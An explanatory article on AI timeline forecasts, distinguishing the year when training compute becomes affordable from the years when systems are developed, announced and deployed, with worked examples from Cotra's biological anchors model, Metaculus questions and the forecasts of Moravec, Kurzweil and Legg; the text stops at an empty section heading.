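# Compute affordability dates and AI development and deployment dates in timeline forecasts

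## What is the difference between an affordability date and an arrival date?

AI timeline forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. Forecasters use two main methods. Some build a model to estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, and then when a developer could pay for it. Others pool many people's judgements through a survey, a tournament or a forecasting site. Both methods produce a year. These years often refer to different events, but readers tend to compare them as if they referred to the same one.

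Two forecasts in circulation in 2022 show the problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, listed both in a review of the field under the heading "Probability of TAI/AGI by…". TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks as well as people can. The biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had a median of 2052. Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, had a median of 2039 as of 11 October 2022. On a quick reading, the two forecasts disagreed by thirteen years about when advanced AI would arrive, although Epoch AI did warn that the entries "forecast slightly different things".

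In the model, 2052 is the median year in which some developer could afford the computation to train a transformative AI system. In the crowd forecast, 2039 is the median year by which someone will have built, tested and publicly announced a general AI system. Developers normally have to be able to pay for a system before they can announce it, so this difference in definitions doesn't explain why the crowd's date is thirteen years earlier. Any delay between the two steps makes the disagreement larger, unless advanced AI can be built more cheaply than the model assumes.

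Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, promised an estimate of when the required computation "may become available", and the accompanying spreadsheet is titled *When required computation may be affordable*. Epoch AI's guide to the report gives its question as the year in which that computation might "become attainable for an AI development project". Speaking to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra called the affordability of the training computation a "proxy" for when transformative AI would arrive, and defined transformative AI by a tenfold speed-up in growth, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. That speed-up would come at the end of a long chain of events that begins when the computation becomes affordable.

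### The chain of events

Eight events lead from having the money for compute to a changed economy. A hypothetical forecaster's dates can show how far apart these events may be, but the first date requires two measures.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, the long first pass over a large body of data, once made up 90–99% of training compute, but developers now also use a lot of compute for synthetic data and later training in reasoning, which regulators' counts often leave out.

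Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms since some base year. If algorithms become three times as efficient, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute. In Tom Davidson's later framework for Open Philanthropy, better software lowers the compute that AGI requires, which is equivalent.

Suppose that in 2030 a forecaster believes a system that could transform the economy would take 10^32 FLOP to train with that year's algorithms, and that the richest developer can pay for 10^27. The forecaster also expects that each year developers will be able to buy four times as much compute and algorithms will become 2.5 times as efficient, so effective compute will grow tenfold a year (4 × 2.5). The shortfall is a factor of 10^5, so the training run becomes affordable after five years, in 2035. That run would use only about 10^30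 FLOP, because better algorithms would have reduced the compute required by a factor of about a hundred.

The same forecaster also has beliefs about the later steps. The lags here are whole years only to keep the steps apart.

| Step | What happens | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The compute becomes affordable: some developer could pay for it | 2035 |
| 2 | A developer commits money, chips and data to the run | 2036 |
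| 3 | Training finishes | 2037 |
| 4 | Testers establish what the system can do | 2038 |
| 5 | The developer announces it | 2039 |
| 6 | The developer releases it | 2040 |
| 7 | People and firms use it widely | 2045 |
| 8 | The economy changes | 2050 |

If asked when advanced AI will arrive, this forecaster could honestly give any date on the list from 2035 to 2050. Two of those dates attributed to different forecasters would look like a disagreement.

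Of these dates, 2035 is the affordability date. The development date, when a system with the required ability has been trained and works, is 2037, although nobody could be sure of it until the tests of 2038. The announcement date is 2039. The deployment date is 2040 if a forecast requires only a first release and 2045 if it requires wide use. "Arrival" can mean the development, announcement or deployment date, and writers often don't say which.

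The first step requires only that a developer *could* pay for the training run, even if no one has ordered a chip. The run also takes time after it is paid for. Filan pointed out to Cotra that 10^30 FLOP would take about 10^5 days, or roughly three centuries, on a machine that performs 10^20 FLOP a second. Cotra replied that much of the work can be done in parallel. Given 100 million data points, developers can often process 100,000 at once, leaving only 1,000 sequential steps. Cotra therefore suspected that the lag would be short for the cheaper training runs in the model and was unsure about the most expensive ones, but admitted to not having looked into the matter much.

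The steps can also happen out of order. In one case Cotra described to Filan, a collection of specialised models, with some conventional programming, transforms the economy before anyone can afford to train a single model that would do it alone. Step 8 then comes before step 1, so the lag between them is negative. Cotra also saw possible delays, since a developer with enough compute might still lack the data or the training environments.

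### Years, medians and the conditions for settling a question

So far the invented forecaster has assigned a single year to each step. Real forecasters spread their belief over many years in a probability distribution, which gives each year a share of the probability and leaves some for very distant dates or for never. In February 2025, the crowd answering Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) gave a 25% probability to a date before late 2026, 50% to one before April 2030 and 75% to one before April 2038. It gave 1.7% to dates after 2199.

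The crowd's median date was April 2030, meaning that it put half of its probability before then and half after. The distribution stretched much further after the median than before it. The median need not be the most likely year, and the crowd was not predicting that the system would appear in 2030.

Medians make the forecasts of 2022 look more opposed than they were. In Epoch AI's review the biological anchors model gave a 10% chance by 2031 and did not reach 90% until after 2100. The Metaculus crowd reached 10% in 2025 and 90% only in 2193. Each median falls well inside the other forecast's range. The chances by a given year also draw together over time:

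| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% |

By the end of the century there is hardly any disagreement left to explain. Most of it concerns whether something could happen soon.

The distribution a model produces may differ from what its builder believes. Cotra told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's, because the model might be wrong. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two kinds of number in separate rows, one for the group's model outputs and one for "all-things-considered" forecasts of what will happen. A crowd forecast belongs with the second kind, since the forecasters may have used one model, several or none.

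Crowd questions also come with resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a question and determining its answer. These specify both the ability a system must have and the event that counts, sometimes through a single verb. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong track records, forecast when a system able to pass a demanding Turing test "is developed". In that test, judges make a serious effort to identify the machine, and its human rivals are in the top 5% and can consult experts. The definition doesn't require an announcement. Read literally, the forecast could come true while the system is still secret, months before the Metaculus question could resolve on the same system.

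An affordability date is harder to observe than an arrival date. Nobody knows the true compute requirement until somebody has met it, so the year in which that much compute first became affordable could pass without anyone noticing. A historian might work out the year afterwards, but a forecasting site would struggle to settle a question about it at the time.

### A different event or a different ability

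Two forecasters with identical beliefs about the future of AI can still publish different years. They may be dating different steps in the chain from affordable compute to deployment, or the same step for systems of different ability.

Two Metaculus questions have different forecast dates because they require different levels of ability. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) covers the same event as the question about general AI, in the same words, but with an easier test. In July 2025, its median forecast was 2 May 2027. Five months earlier, the median for the harder test was April 2030. Both questions date the public announcement, so the three-year gap is not due to how long companies take to announce a system.

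A forecast posted on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 shows how two dates can differ because they mark different events. The forecaster defined AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. According to a reader's restatement there, the forecaster also gave even odds that AI would be doing half of all knowledge jobs within ten years of that point. Being intelligent enough for a job and doing it are separate steps, and these odds leave an even chance that the second takes more than a decade to follow the first.

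The two differences can be hard to separate, because some definitions describe an ability in terms of an event. The AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder milestone as AI so good at programming that the leading company would keep it over its human programmers if it had to choose. The definition uses this hypothetical staffing decision to measure how good the system is, so the company could reach the milestone without firing anyone or releasing or announcing anything.

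The 2052 and 2039 dates differ in both ways. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a human overall, with superhuman abilities in some areas and gaps in others, as long as many copies of it could automate a wide range of work. The Metaculus question is about a general system that passes a set of tests. It isn't obvious which standard is harder to meet.

Even after adjusting for both differences, people may still disagree about the world. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, gives an example. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Later data from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold a year, with compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient. Davidson's model originally gave a median of 2043 for AGI. When John Crox reran it with the newer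 growth rates, it gave 2030. Changing only the inputs moved the date by thirteen years, as much as the gap between 2052 and 2039.

An affordability date and an arrival date mark different events, and the time between them affects any comparison between a compute model's forecast and a crowd's. This still matters for forecasts made after 2022. In early December 2026, the Metaculus estimate for general AI was 15 April 2030, the same year as Crox's result. If a compute model's 2030 is only the year when some developer can afford the training run, a crowd with the same beliefs about compute and the same standard of ability should give a later date. The gap should be the time the crowd thinks the developer needs to train, test and announce the system.

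## How did early hardware-based forecasts get from computing power to an AI date?

Cotra's model estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative system. Earlier hardware-based forecasts estimated when a computer as fast as the human brain would be cheap. The best-known came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer; and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. A forecaster using this method estimates how many operations the brain performs per second, then extends the historical fall in the price of computing until a machine of that speed is cheap enough. This gives a date for the hardware, but an AI date also requires a view on how long the software will take, and the three forecasters differed on this.

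### Moravec's brain estimate and the choice of price

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, the patch of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. Moravec estimated that the retina checks about a million points for edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

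In Hanson and others' *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg used a different method, counting signals between groups of cells in the cortex, and arrived at 10^16, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. But if computer performance doubled every year, as Moravec believed it was doing by the late 1990s, a hundredfold error would move the hardware date by less than seven years.

The choice of price had a much larger effect. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed his own successive forecasts:

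| When Moravec made the estimate | Operations per second | Who pays, and how much | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A national effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | The buyer of a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | The buyer of a $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

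Between the first row and the last, the brain estimate rose a hundredfold, while the assumed budget fell by a factor of more than a million. In Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, the difference in price alone moves the date by twenty years. The book predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would reach the same speed by 2030.

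Moravec chose the low price because he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were plentiful. He expected the largest supercomputers to be fast enough by about 2008, but thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. When a commentator, David Villa, suggested that proving it could be done might be worth the money, Moravec answered that a serious attempt would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people saw the need. His hardware date therefore already includes some of the delay between when someone could afford the hardware and when they would choose to buy it for this purpose.

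### Why Moravec added no time for software

Moravec's hardware and AI dates nearly coincide. In his 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He estimated that personal computers were a million times less powerful than the brain and allowed 30 or 40 years to close the gap, which gives a hardware date between 2029 and 2039. Even that was cautious, because a factor of a million is about twenty doublings, which would take only about twenty years at the rate he reported for the 1990s, one doubling a year.

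Moravec expected the software to be hard, but thought engineers would write it while the hardware improved. He predicted that companies would sell robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard by 2010, then of a mouse, then of a monkey, and that sales of each generation would fund the next. He expected most of the programming to be done by the time a computer could match a human brain.

In a reply to Hanson, the economist who opened the 1998 exchange, Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" and offered a toy model. Researchers start with computers that run 10^8 instructions a second, AI needs 10^14, and the price of computing halves every year. Full AI arrives in year 20. If the funders dismiss half of the researchers and double the computing power of the rest, it arrives in year 19. If they keep only ten people and give each a supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year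 14, though Moravec doubted that ten people could make the necessary discoveries by then. Even if they did, few buyers would have a use for an AI that cost $10 million a year, and most people would wait several more years for the price to fall. The model includes a gap between development and wide deployment, but in the ordinary case it adds no delay for software after the hardware is ready.

Moravec's evidence was that programs for reading text, recognising speech and steering vehicles had improved as their computers got faster. He attributed AI's slow progress between 1960 and 1990 to a lack of computing power. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold in that period, but AI researchers were short of money and kept working on machines that ran about a million instructions a second. If Moravec was right, affordability dates may be too early as forecasts of AI, because powerful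 computers existed for years before AI researchers got to use them.

Hanson thought the evidence was selective, because many AI researchers had avoided vision and speech on the grounds that computer speed limited progress there. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and faster chips would not necessarily help with those. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, recalled that the "fifth generation" computing project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines could make per second, and that little had come of it. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but held that speed was what mattered under the conditions at the time.

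### The gap in Kurzweil's and Legg's dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gave separate dates for hardware and software. He expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a computer that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. This AI date is about nineteen years after the supercomputer date and nine years after the personal computer date.

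Kurzweil left a gap between the hardware and AI dates because he planned to copy the software from the brain. Researchers would scan the brain, model it region by region and build programs on the same principles. In 2005 they had models of a couple of dozen regions out of several hundred. Kurzweil said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and expected a detailed understanding of every region within two decades. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he called processing power necessary but not sufficient. He again expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by around 2020 and the software to be "largely mastered" by 2029.

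The length of the gap is the weak part of this argument. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out that Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, but never converts that growth into years or compares it with the growth of hardware. Even with exponential growth, the software could arrive decades late if understanding of the brain starts from a low enough level. AI Impacts also reconstructs Kurzweil's better-known date of 2045 for the "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, using only the quantity of computing hardware.

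Legg expected a shorter gap between hardware and AI. According to Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, he expected computers capable of 10^18 FLOP per second to be commonplace by 2020 and human-level AI to arrive between about 2025 and 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. The interval starts two years before the hardware date, so Legg left some chance that AI would come first. At the end of 2011 he restated the forecast as a skewed distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, provided that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. His forecast has barely changed since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives even odds by that year for a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional human achievements, three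 to six years later.

| Forecast | Hardware date | AI date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1999 | 2029–2039 | 2040 | Almost none |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2010 (supercomputer), 2020 (personal computer) | 2029 | 19 or 9 years |
| Legg, 2009 | 2020 | 2025–2028 | 5–8 years |

### The cost of finding the program

In the interview with Filan, Cotra named Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as part of this tradition, and said that such forecasts tended to put AGI between 2010 and 2030. She thought this was too early because the forecasters had underestimated how hard it would be to find the brain's program once they had a computer able to run it. Her criticism concerns the computation needed to find the program rather than a delay, since machine learning finds a program by training, which takes far more computation than running the result for a moment.

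Cotra's central estimate for running a human brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, and her estimates for training a model of about the brain's size start at roughly 10^31 FLOP. A single computer running at 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 300 million years to do that much computation.

The criticism only partly fits Moravec. He argued that trial and error could feasibly find the program, since evolution had done so in at most 10^18 "survival experiments". In his 1998 paper, he also expected manufacturers to train robot minds on central computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, and then copy the results into every machine. A computer a thousand times faster than his estimate for the brain would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. Moravec therefore did allow for training compute, but Cotra's lowest figure for a brain-sized model is about three million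 times larger.

The $1,000 test also made the dates in early forecasts too late, because it assumed a tiny budget. A company that expects to sell millions of copies of a trained system can spend billions of dollars on training it, long before a household can afford one brain's worth of computing. This error partly cancels the error of leaving out the cost of training, which made the dates too early, but the method gives no way to tell which is larger.

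### When the last ingredient sets the date

Sandberg later built a more formal alternative for one route to AI, whole brain emulation, in which researchers scan a brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy of it. This requires fast enough hardware, funding, a good enough scanner and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, but it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Each requirement will be met at its own uncertain date, and emulation arrives when the last one is met.

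Sandberg's model is a Monte Carlo simulation: a computer repeatedly draws a random possible date for each ingredient and calculates when emulation would arrive. If one draw gives hardware in 2035, neuroscience in 2041 and scanning in 2048, emulation arrives in 2048, thirteen years after the hardware. Together, the draws give a probability distribution for the date of emulation.

Suppose, for illustration, that emulation requires hardware, scanning and neuroscience, and that each is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2050, with a median of 2040. If the dates are independent, the chance that all three have arrived by 2040 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. That chance doesn't reach 50% until around 2046, when each ingredient has a 79% chance of having arrived, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.5. The median date for emulation is therefore about six years later than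 the median for hardware, even though no ingredient is expected to be slower than any other.

The delay shrinks if the dates tend to move together. For example, a surge of funding could bring all three forward, or a long recession could push them all back. If the three always arrived in the same year, there would be no delay.

| How the three dates are related | Chance that all have arrived by 2040 | Median date for emulation |
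|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 2046 |
| Even odds of arriving together or independently | 31% | 2044 |
| Always arrive together | 50% | 2040 |

Correlation between the dates removes only the delay that comes from uncertainty. If the median date for the necessary neuroscience were 2060, the median date for emulation could not be earlier, however closely the dates were linked.

The earlier forecasts fit the same rule. By calling hardware the "pacing factor", Moravec in effect claimed that it is nearly always the last ingredient to arrive, so AI should arrive when the hardware does. Kurzweil expected software to arrive last, but he tied it to hardware by arguing that better computers produce better brain scans. That link is a reason to expect a shorter gap between hardware and software than between two unrelated technologies.

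### How well the forecasts have held up

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, whose own model extrapolates from AI performance on coding tasks, judged that forecasts based on the brain's computing power had a surprisingly good record. It singled out Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, and compared their forecasts with what their contemporaries would probably have said. The Metaculus estimate of April 2030 for general AI gives this judgment some support, since it is within about two years of the dates Kurzweil and Legg gave long before modern language models existed. This agreement supports the idea that growth in computing is a useful guide to the rough date, but it is only agreement between forecasts, because general AI hasn't arrived yet.

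The track record of these forecasts is much weaker evidence about the time needed for software than about hardware. Moravec allowed almost no time for software, Legg five to eight years and Kurzweil nine or more, yet all three are credited with doing well. A forecast can also get the AI date right by combining a hardware date that is too early with a software delay that is too long.

Readers disagree about which date *Mind Children* gives for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project says 2010, the year by which, according to the book, a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough. Other readers have put the date as late as the 2030s.

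The hardware half of that 1988 forecast came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that cost about $6 million and, as Moravec noted, ran at more than 10^13 operations a second. If 10^13 was enough, human-level AI has lagged more than twenty years behind affordable hardware. But by 2004 Moravec had raised his estimate of the requirement to 10^14, and Cotra later added the computation needed for training. Either slow progress in software or too low an estimate of the requirement could explain the delay.

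## How does the biological anchors model calculate its date, and what does the date mean?

Cotra's model extends the older comparison between computers and brains to include the computation needed for training. It first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. It then projects, for each later year, how much computation a developer could buy and how much algorithmic progress will have reduced the requirement. The affordability date is when the amount a developer could buy first meets the requirement.

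Cotra released the model as a draft in 2020, writing in *Draft report on AI timelines* that most of the work had gone into the structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### How much computation training would take

For most of its anchors, the model multiplies three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

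A second of experience is the time a model takes to process as much information as a person would in one second. A language model processes about three or four words of text in that time.

Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model is 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain. She told Filan that things people design tend to be worse than what evolution produced. For example, an eye has more resolution than a camera and takes less energy to make. Cotra thought this would make a network a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain, but she reduced the gap by one order of magnitude because a transformative model wouldn't need all of a person's abilities.

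The number of data points depends on the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A network running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters if it resembled the networks of 2020. Cotra estimated from experiments on language models that the data needed grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so doubling the parameters requires about 1.7 times as much data. This relationship gives roughly 10^13 data points for the network described above.

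The remaining quantity is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model must go through before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, a few minutes at most for handling a customer's phone call, and millions of seconds for learning a new skill over several months. Cotra called this length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

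With a horizon of one second, the central estimates multiply to 10^16 × 1 × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP. Cotra used full probability distributions rather than central estimates, and the middle of the resulting distribution is about ten times higher, near 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon. A task with a horizon of 10^4 seconds, a little under three hours, would therefore take about 10^34 FLOP.

Cotra split this calculation into three anchors, for short, medium and long horizons, and added three others based on different biological comparisons. The medians below come from Epoch AI's guide to the report, and the weights are Cotra's.

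| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network somewhat larger than a brain, with horizons from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with long horizons | 10^33 | 10% |
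| Medium horizon | The same network as for short horizons, with horizons from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network again, with horizons from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes what all animal brains computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is larger than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor best describes the minimum computation needed. The evolution anchor assumes the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm. A population of about 10^21 such creatures, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second, would perform 10^41 FLOP in total over 10^16 seconds.

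Cotra gave a 10% weight to the possibility that none of the anchors is enough, and in that case the model includes no chance of transformative AI this century. The model's probability can therefore never rise above 90%. Cotra thought a weight of 25% would also be defensible, which would lower the ceiling to 75%.

Cotra also treated the absence of transformative AI in 2020 as evidence about how much computation it requires. Training DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computation, or somewhat more, were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon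 anchor's.

This step assumes that the lag between affordability and development is fairly short. At AlphaStar's price per FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $100 million, which large companies could easily have paid. But if developers usually took ten years to turn affordable compute into a working system, a requirement of 10^25 FLOP would be compatible with the evidence available in 2020. Cotra's argument would then be much weaker, and the low requirements would deserve more probability than she gave them.

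### When a developer could pay for it

The second half of the model starts in 2025. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP that year and that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion, so the largest run would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Three trends then close the gap between that amount and the compute required.

The price of computing halves every 2.5 years. The requirement halves every two to three years as algorithms improve. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

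Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. In a passage reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, she explains that she chose a slower rate because researchers can't directly optimise a transformative task that no model can yet do. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and her estimate for them turned out to be the model's largest error.

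Cotra based the limit on spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggested that a government could spend around 0.75% of GDP a year for about four years. She raised this to 1% for five years because transformative AI would be worth more. That makes a total budget of 5% of one year's GDP. She assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, which leaves 1% of GDP for the run.

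Suppose the requirement in 2025 is 10^34 FLOP and that it halves every three years. With spending doubling every 2 years and computing prices halving every 2.5 years, the developer gets closer to the requirement each year by a factor of

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/3) = 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.26 ≈ 2.35

The shortfall in 2025 is a factor of 10^34 ÷ (4 × 10^26), or 2.5 × 10^7. With growth by a factor of 2.35 a year, closing it takes just under 20 years, so the run would become affordable at the end of 2044.

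It would also cost about $1 trillion, which is over the limit. If the largest economy had a GDP of $21 trillion in 2020, roughly that of the United States, and grows by 3% a year, then 1% of its GDP will be about $440 billion in 2045. Spending reaches the limit in 2042, at around $400 billion, when the developer is still short by a factor of about nine. After that, the budget grows by only 3% a year instead of 41%, and the combined factor falls from 2.35 to 1.71. Closing the gap then takes about four years instead of two and a half, which moves the affordability date to the middle of 2046.

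| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget for a run | Affordable compute (FLOP) | Compute required (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 10^34 |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2.0 × 10^29 | 9.9 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10^30 | 3.1 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | 1.0 × 10^20 | $440 billion (at the limit) | 4.5 × 10^31 | 9.8 × 10^31 |
| 2047 | 1.8 × 10^20 | $466 billion (at the limit) | 8.3 × 10^31 | 6.2 × 10^31 |

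The limit delays this date by only a year and a half, but it delays larger runs by more. It doesn't affect a run that needs 10^32 FLOP, which becomes affordable in 2039, before spending reaches the limit. It delays a run that needs 10^37 FLOP from 2053 to 2059. Without the limit, that run would cost $16 trillion in 2053, more than a quarter of the largest economy's output that year.

Based on these figures, if the true requirement is ten times larger than the estimate, the date is 2.7 years later while spending is still growing quickly, and 4.3 years later once spending has reached the limit. A development lag of three or four years therefore has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in the requirement.

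The worked example is simpler than Cotra's model, in which hardware and algorithms improve more slowly as they approach an upper limit. It also counts algorithmic progress only from 2025. If the 10^34 FLOP figure assumes 2020 algorithms, five years of progress will have cut it by a factor of about three by 2025, and the date becomes 2044.

The same method comes close to the full model's median, though partly by luck, given the simplifications. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson used Cotra's distribution of requirements and gave his median as 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve from 2020 onwards, a run of that size becomes affordable in late 2052.

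Forecasters can also supply the inputs to this kind of model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), people with strong forecasting records answered questions about the future of technology. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their predictions differed substantially from Cotra's on hardware costs, spending and algorithms. The institute then ran Cotra's model with the forecasters' figures, but kept her distribution of requirements because the tournament had no question about it. The model still produces an affordability date when forecasters supply the inputs.

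### What the median of 2052 claims

For each year, the model compares the compute a developer could buy with the distribution of compute requirements. The probability for that year is the share of the distribution that falls below the affordable amount. This is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

Read literally, the median means there is a 50% chance that by 2052 some developer will be able and willing to pay for the final training run of a single transformative model. It includes willingness because the spending trend is a forecast of what developers would choose to pay, not the most they could raise.

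The number also depends on conditions that the model doesn't forecast. Cotra assumed, when estimating the requirement, that developers would have the necessary data and training environments. The 2020 report also didn't model outside events that could stop AI research, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. A war or a strict international ban could prevent developers from building the system even if the compute became affordable on schedule.

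The 2052 date includes no time for people to adopt the model, although the word "transformative" makes it sound as if it does. Cotra told Filan that she was estimating the cost of training one model which, "if many copies of it were deployed everywhere", would bring about a change like the Industrial Revolution. This hypothetical deployment defines how capable the model must be. For example, a model would count as transformative in 2020 if it were so capable that releasing it that year would have doubled the economy within a couple of years.

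Cotra chose affordability as a proxy because it was concrete enough to calculate. Filan asked how the proxy's error compared with the uncertainty inside the model. Cotra thought the error was considerable but smaller, since the model's estimates of the compute requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. At 2.7 years or more for each order of magnitude, that range covers at least 59 years. A lag of a few years is small by comparison, but it can still matter when someone compares the model's median with another median.

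To turn the median into a date for transformative AI itself, Cotra guessed that the reasons to expect it later and the reasons to expect it earlier roughly cancelled out around the middle of the distribution, and rounded 2052 to 2050. As a forecast of arrival, 2050 therefore allows no net lag after the system becomes affordable to train. Developers may still need time to train and test it, but the forecast assumes that this delay is offset by the chance that a cheaper route to transformative AI works first.

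### The preparation time inside the requirement

To turn an affordability date into a development date, a forecaster must add the time a developer still needs to produce a working system. Cotra's compute requirement already assumes some of the work of design, experiments and training, so adding the full time for all three would count some of that work twice.

Davidson's report defines the requirement as the amount of compute with which the experts of 2020 could train AGI if they had about two to five years to "experiment with the new quantity of compute and design a training run". Cotra's report allows the same period, which comes from her definition of technical difficulty. For the genome anchor, she asks whether researchers could design a network with so few parameters "given ~2-5 years of trying". The lifetime anchor could hold if researchers found a way to train a large model on far less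 data in that time.

The allowance affects how much compute is required. Cotra estimated the requirement for a team with several years to experiment. A team that had to start its largest run on the day the computers arrived would probably choose a poor design and need more compute to make up for it. But the model calculates its date by comparing affordable and required compute in each year, without adding the two to five years for preparation.

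Whether a forecaster should add those years depends on when researchers do the preparation. In the thought experiment, researchers used to runs of about 10^23 FLOP suddenly receive perhaps a hundred billion times as much compute, so they must do all their experiments with it afterwards. Real developers scale up gradually. In the worked example, the run becomes affordable in mid-2046, but a developer could already afford a run about a sixth as large five years earlier, and one more than half as large two years earlier. Developers could do much of the experimenting on those smaller runs.

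Suppose design takes three years and training takes one. If the developer finishes the design while compute is still growing, the system is ready in 2047. If none of the design work can start until the full amount of compute is available, the system is ready in 2050. A forecaster who adds three years for the allowance and then a four-year development lag counts the design work twice and gets 2053.

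Cotra's spending limit assumes a five-year project in which the final training run takes only a fifth of the money, so the budget leaves room for years of other work on the project. A developer could do much of this work before the final run becomes affordable.

The earlier dates seem more likely to be right, because developers have a strong reason to prepare for their next large run before they can pay for it. Some problems may still appear only at full size, and fixing them would take extra time. The allowance covers only experiments and design, so a forecaster can add time for the later steps of training, testing and the decision to announce or release the system without double-counting.

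### How the affordability date became an "AGI date"

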